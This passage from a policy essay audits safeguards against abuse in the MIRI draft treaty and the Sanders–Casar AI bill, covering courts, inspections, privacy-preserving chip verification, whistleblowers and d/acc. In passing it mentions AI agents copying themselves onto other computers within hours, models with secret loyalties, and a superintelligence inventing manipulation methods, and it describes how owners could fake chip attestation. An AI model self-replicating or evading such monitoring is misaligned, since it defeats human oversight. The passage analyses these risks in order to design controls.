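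The MIRI draft divides the work less than it appears to. The Executive Council appoints the technical body's head and approves surprise inspections, but it also rules on violations and can require a country to give up AI hardware. In each country, one agency would both keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden topics and impose penalties on them. A researcher who accidentally discovered a dangerous method might hesitate to report it to an agency that could punish them for finding it.

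The Sanders–Casar bill would let one department both write the rules and grant approvals. In the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the rules. However, the board of experts could only advise. Prison sentences, at least, would require a trial.

Three bodies take longer to act than one, and AI agents might copy themselves onto other computers within hours. To save time, inspectors could order a stop of, say, three days without prior approval, and a separate body would then have to confirm it.

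The separation also depends on who appoints the heads of the three bodies. If a president can choose and dismiss all of them, the bodies are separate in name only. To address this problem, Ackerman proposed giving opposition parties a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency.

### Court review

Courts matter most when officials use an AI law against people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. If an agency seizes a newspaper's computers on the pretext of looking for chips, the editor needs someone outside the agency who can order their return. The MIRI draft gives nobody that power. Disputes go to the Executive Council, and only member countries can raise them. Scher and colleagues modelled the disputes article partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no such clause.

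Judges can also weaken a law that works. For decades, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called Chevron deference. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* predicted that ending it would dramatically affect what federal agencies could regulate, and the Supreme Court ended it in June 2024. An AI department that wanted to count a new kind of system as "advanced AI" would now have to convince a judge that the law covered it. That would keep the department from stretching its powers, but it could let a dangerous system escape regulation because nobody had imagined it when Congress wrote the definition.

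Delay can also hurt either side. The order against Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an ordinary lawsuit could easily have outlasted it. One compromise is to let officials halt a training run first and go to court within a few days, since the company can restart the run later. Officials would still need a warrant before reading anyone's messages, because they can't unlearn what they read.

### Checking chips without reading users' work

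To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know whether a cluster of chips is training a new model or running an existing one, but not what anyone is asking the model. If they could detect training without seeing users' questions, chip controls would be far less useful to a secret police, and monitoring chips would be less likely to expand into monitoring people.

Some fairly simple methods come close. When many chips train a model together, they must exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and colleagues point out that connecting them with slow cables would let people run existing models but not train large new ones, at least with the algorithms of 2025. An inspector could check the cables without looking at the data. Meters for power, heat and network traffic also give some idea of what the chips are doing. For a more exact check, the owner could declare every job and inspectors could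 rerun a sample to see whether the results match, although whoever reruns a job may see what is in it.

A more ambitious idea is for the chips to report on themselves. Some already produce a signed statement of what software they are running, which is called remote attestation. In October 2025 academic researchers announced an attack, TEE.fail, that used less than $1,000 of equipment to steal the signing keys from current server processors. With those keys, they could fake the evidence that Nvidia's AI chips were running in their protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the likely cheat under a treaty is the data centre's owner, who has that access.

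Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data that went into it. In 2024 a system called zkLLM produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters while keeping the model itself secret. It took up to 15 minutes to prove a calculation that normally takes a fraction of a second, which is too slow for checking a whole data centre.

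Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could withstand a government trying to cheat in secret. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress and still considered that estimate the most relevant. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to stay off. If a restriction ought to last only three and a half years, on-chip monitoring, the less intrusive option, might be ready just as the restriction was ending.

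Sceptics think the search for such a restriction could fail, because nobody knows of a technical method that detects only the dangerous uses of AI chips and leaves everyone else's work private. This is a strong objection to rules about what people may use AI for, since a power meter can't show whether a model is designing a bridge or its own successor. The objection is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which slow cables could do much to enforce. But that limit is also getting harder to enforce, because in reinforcement learning developers train a model partly by running it over and over, so training looks more like ordinary use than it once did.

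Private verification therefore looks plausible for large training runs if inspectors are on site. Nobody has shown that it works remotely against an owner who cheats, and it may never work for monitoring how AI is used. The claim that chip controls can respect privacy gets weaker the longer governments wait, because inspectors may eventually have to monitor use as well (Step 1).

### What nuclear inspectors are allowed to ask

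Nuclear inspection shows how a strict authority can keep to a narrow job. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 facilities, using some 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that someone has opened a container, but they learn nothing from it about the staff's political views. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could stay outside certain factories for up to thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. They could not enter the factories or the vehicles.

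Permanent inspectors need not be oppressive either. Two of them work at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without one, but hardly anyone sees these inspectors as a step towards dictatorship.

These mandates stay narrow partly because inspectors look for particular objects, and looking for chips is harder than looking for uranium (Step 2). The limits on widening a mandate are easier to copy. In 1997 the agency's board approved a protocol that lets inspectors look more widely for undeclared material, but it applies only in countries that accept it. Agency staff also face criminal penalties for leaking what they learn.

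The MIRI draft includes some of the same limits. A country can object to particular inspectors, it doesn't have to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year, and the inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But other clauses undo part of this protection. The technical body can change its own monitoring methods unless the United States or China vetoes the change. It also has to give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered, including anything it finds out about, for example, a Brazilian university's research.

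A narrow mandate makes cheating easier, so inspectors may need intelligence from governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency needed such help to uncover Iran's undeclared enrichment. But governments can also use inspections to spy. In 1999 American officials admitted that American agents had worked under cover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A sensible rule would let governments share intelligence with inspectors, but let inspectors share only evidence of violations with governments. The MIRI draft does nearly the reverse, and China and the United States probably wouldn't sign it otherwise, because neither would trust the technical body's word about the other.

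### Rules for the government's own AI

A rule that binds the government's own projects is the most valuable safeguard for anyone who mainly fears that rulers would exempt themselves from a ban (Step 4).

Article IV of the MIRI draft forbids both governments and companies to exceed the training limits, but it lets the Director-General authorise larger runs for activities that seem safe, unless a Council member objects. Article VII gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want anyone monitoring their data centres. A government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at these sites.

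According to Sanders and Casar's summary, their bill's ban on superintelligence applies to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that "person" in a law does not include the government, and lawyers could argue for years about whether "entity" does. Naming federal agencies, the armed forces and their contractors in the bill would make clear that the ban covers them.

A government that obeyed its own limits on AI would have to catch secret projects without having more advanced AI than those projects used. It would also have to open some military sites to outside inspectors. Automated monitoring could reduce the need for such access, but it isn't yet reliable enough to replace inspectors.

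If governments later set up a single project to build advanced AI, it would need internal limits too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a board approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in research, and that oversight increase as AI speeds up the research. These limits mainly address the risk of losing control. To make a seizure of power harder, the board would also need members whom the head of government can't dismiss, and outsiders would have to test the models for secret loyalties.

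### Publication and whistleblowers

Courts and legislators can't correct an abuse they never hear about. If an authority publishes its criteria, the number of people it questions and its reasons for refusing licences, journalists can notice when it starts investigating people who own no large clusters. The authority should keep some of its methods for finding hidden chips secret, because cheats would read the same reports, but it has much less reason to hide what is forbidden or how often it refuses licences.

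The MIRI draft requires a country that uses force to publish which sites it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop. The rules on ordinary inspections are weaker. They let the technical body release what it learns from testing models if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Evidence that inspectors were harassing someone would not obviously qualify. To protect researchers' privacy, Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the practices of intelligence agencies, which often forbid passing on shared information, possibly even to oversight bodies, without permission from the agency that supplied it. That would withhold information from the people most likely to discover an abuse.

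The draft does much more for whistleblowers. It protects employees, contractors, officials and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and has member countries offer them asylum. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives no such protection to people who inform nuclear inspectors. However, the draft's protections apply only to reports of a violation of the agreement or some other serious risk of human extinction. They clearly cover an engineer who reveals a secret data centre, but may not cover an inspector who reveals that colleagues are giving the police a list of dissidents.

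American legislators could leave a similar gap. The U.S. Senate's *A bill to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers reporting AI security vulnerabilities* covers reports of security lapses, breaches of federal law on AI and failures to deal with substantial AI dangers. An official who used an AI agency's files against a political opponent might be breaking some other law, so a report of it might not be protected. Protecting reports about the agency itself would barely weaken control over AI, provided that staff could make them through a secure channel without publishing dangerous research.

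### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Section 215 of the Patriot Act had several of these safeguards: an expiry date, a special court that approved the government's requests, and oversight by committees in Congress. The National Security Agency still used it to collect records of a huge share of Americans' phone calls. The court, which heard only the government's side, had secretly accepted that all those records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Congress renewed the law more than once while many members didn't know how it was being used. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't allow the programme.

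The main failure was in the criteria. Legislators can't sensibly debate a renewal if they don't know how officials interpret the law, and a court can't check officials well if nobody argues against them. The order against Claude Fable 5 had a milder form of the same problem, since it cited a security concern without giving the company details. An AI law could let officials keep particular evidence secret but require them to publish every interpretation that extends their powers.

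Renewals can also become a formality. A 1976 law requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency. Congress mostly ignored that duty, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Article III of the MIRI draft does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing an urgent 30-day change on day 31.

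Exemptions for the enforcer are harder to spot, because they often look like sensible details. The clause on sensitive sites in the MIRI draft might cover a few military computers unrelated to AI, or it might grow to cover a government's entire AI programme. Inspectors could publish how much computing power is exempt without revealing where it is, and a sudden increase would be a warning.

One test of a safeguard is how often it has stopped something. From 1979 to 2012, the special court that approved the phone records programme rejected 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications. That count proves little by itself, because officials may have applied only when they had a good case. But if an authority's overseers had gone several years without refusing a request, shortening a power or compensating a victim, it would be reasonable to assume that they weren't restraining it.

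### Auditing the two strict texts

The table shows whether the MIRI draft and the Sanders–Casar bill include each safeguard. For the bill, "unclear" means that its sponsors' summaries don't settle whether it includes the safeguard.

| Safeguard | MIRI draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry date with rising majorities** | **Absent.** Unlimited duration (XV.1); a review conference every three years can't end the agreement (XIV.5) | **Absent.** The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until the department is staffed and has set rules |
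| **Separate bodies to inspect, decide and punish** | **Absent.** The Council approves inspections, judges violations and orders penalties (III.3, XI.3) | **Absent** for rules and approvals, which one department handles; **unclear** who would order a company to dissolve |
| **Court review** | **Absent.** Disputes go to the Council (XI.2) | **Unclear.** American law usually lets companies challenge an agency in court, but the summaries don't mention it |
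| **Chip checks that don't reveal users' work** | **Unclear.** Methods range from power meters to reruns of jobs (VII.1); medium-sized training runs require access to all code and data (IV.2) | **Unclear.** The department monitors frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", by unstated methods |
| **Rules that bind the government's own AI** | **Present** (IV.1), with possible exemptions (IV.4) and lighter access to sensitive sites (VII.5) | **Unclear.** The ban covers any "person or entity" |
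| **Publication of criteria and decisions** | **Present** for the use of force (XII.6); **absent** as a duty for most other decisions (XIII.3) | **Unclear.** The department must set "clear rules", but the summaries don't mention publishing its decisions |
| **Whistleblower protection** | **Present** for reports of violations (X.2); **unclear** for abuses by inspectors | **Unclear.** The summaries don't mention it |

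Congress could fill several of the gaps in the bill with little downside. It could name federal agencies in the ban, protect staff who report abuses and make the department publish its reasons for refusing a charter, all without letting a dangerous model through.

The MIRI draft is harder to fix. Scher and colleagues see it as a strength that loosening the rules requires consensus, because this protects the agreement from short-term pressure. That is reasonable for the training limit, since one mistake might be irreversible, but less convincing for the power to track where researchers work. That power could lapse every three years unless members voted to renew it at the review conference, while the training limit stayed in place. But if the monitoring of research lapsed and someone found a way to train AI with much less computing power, the limit might soon offer little protection.

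### Faster defences instead of stronger powers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather reduce the need for such powers. In a 2023 essay he proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. He calls this d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. For example, cleaner indoor air and quicker vaccines would make an engineered virus less deadly, and more secure software would leave fewer computers for a botnet to hijack.

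The idea appeals to people who fear both dangers because defences such as air filters can't be used to coerce anyone. Better defences would also weaken the argument for mass surveillance in Step 2, which depends on destroying things remaining easier than protecting them.

Scher and colleagues support building defences but doubt they would be enough. Attacks with some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may always be far cheaper than any defence. Even where defences could eventually work, attackers might strike before they are ready. For example, AI that can break into important computer systems will probably exist before people finish securing them all. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had prepared for.

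The last objection is the most serious. Better defences would also do little about gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack. But they could make smaller disasters less common, which would give governments fewer excuses to demand emergency powers. They are therefore well worth having with or without a restriction, but they could not replace one if superintelligence would be as dangerous as Scher and colleagues think.

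In 2025 Buterin suggested building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, for use if milder measures such as liability laws prove too weak. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same approval would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off an opponent's data centre and leave an ally's running. But a government that made its own chips could build them without this lock. The three bodies also could not stop one reckless company without stopping everyone else who relied on the locked chips, including hospitals.
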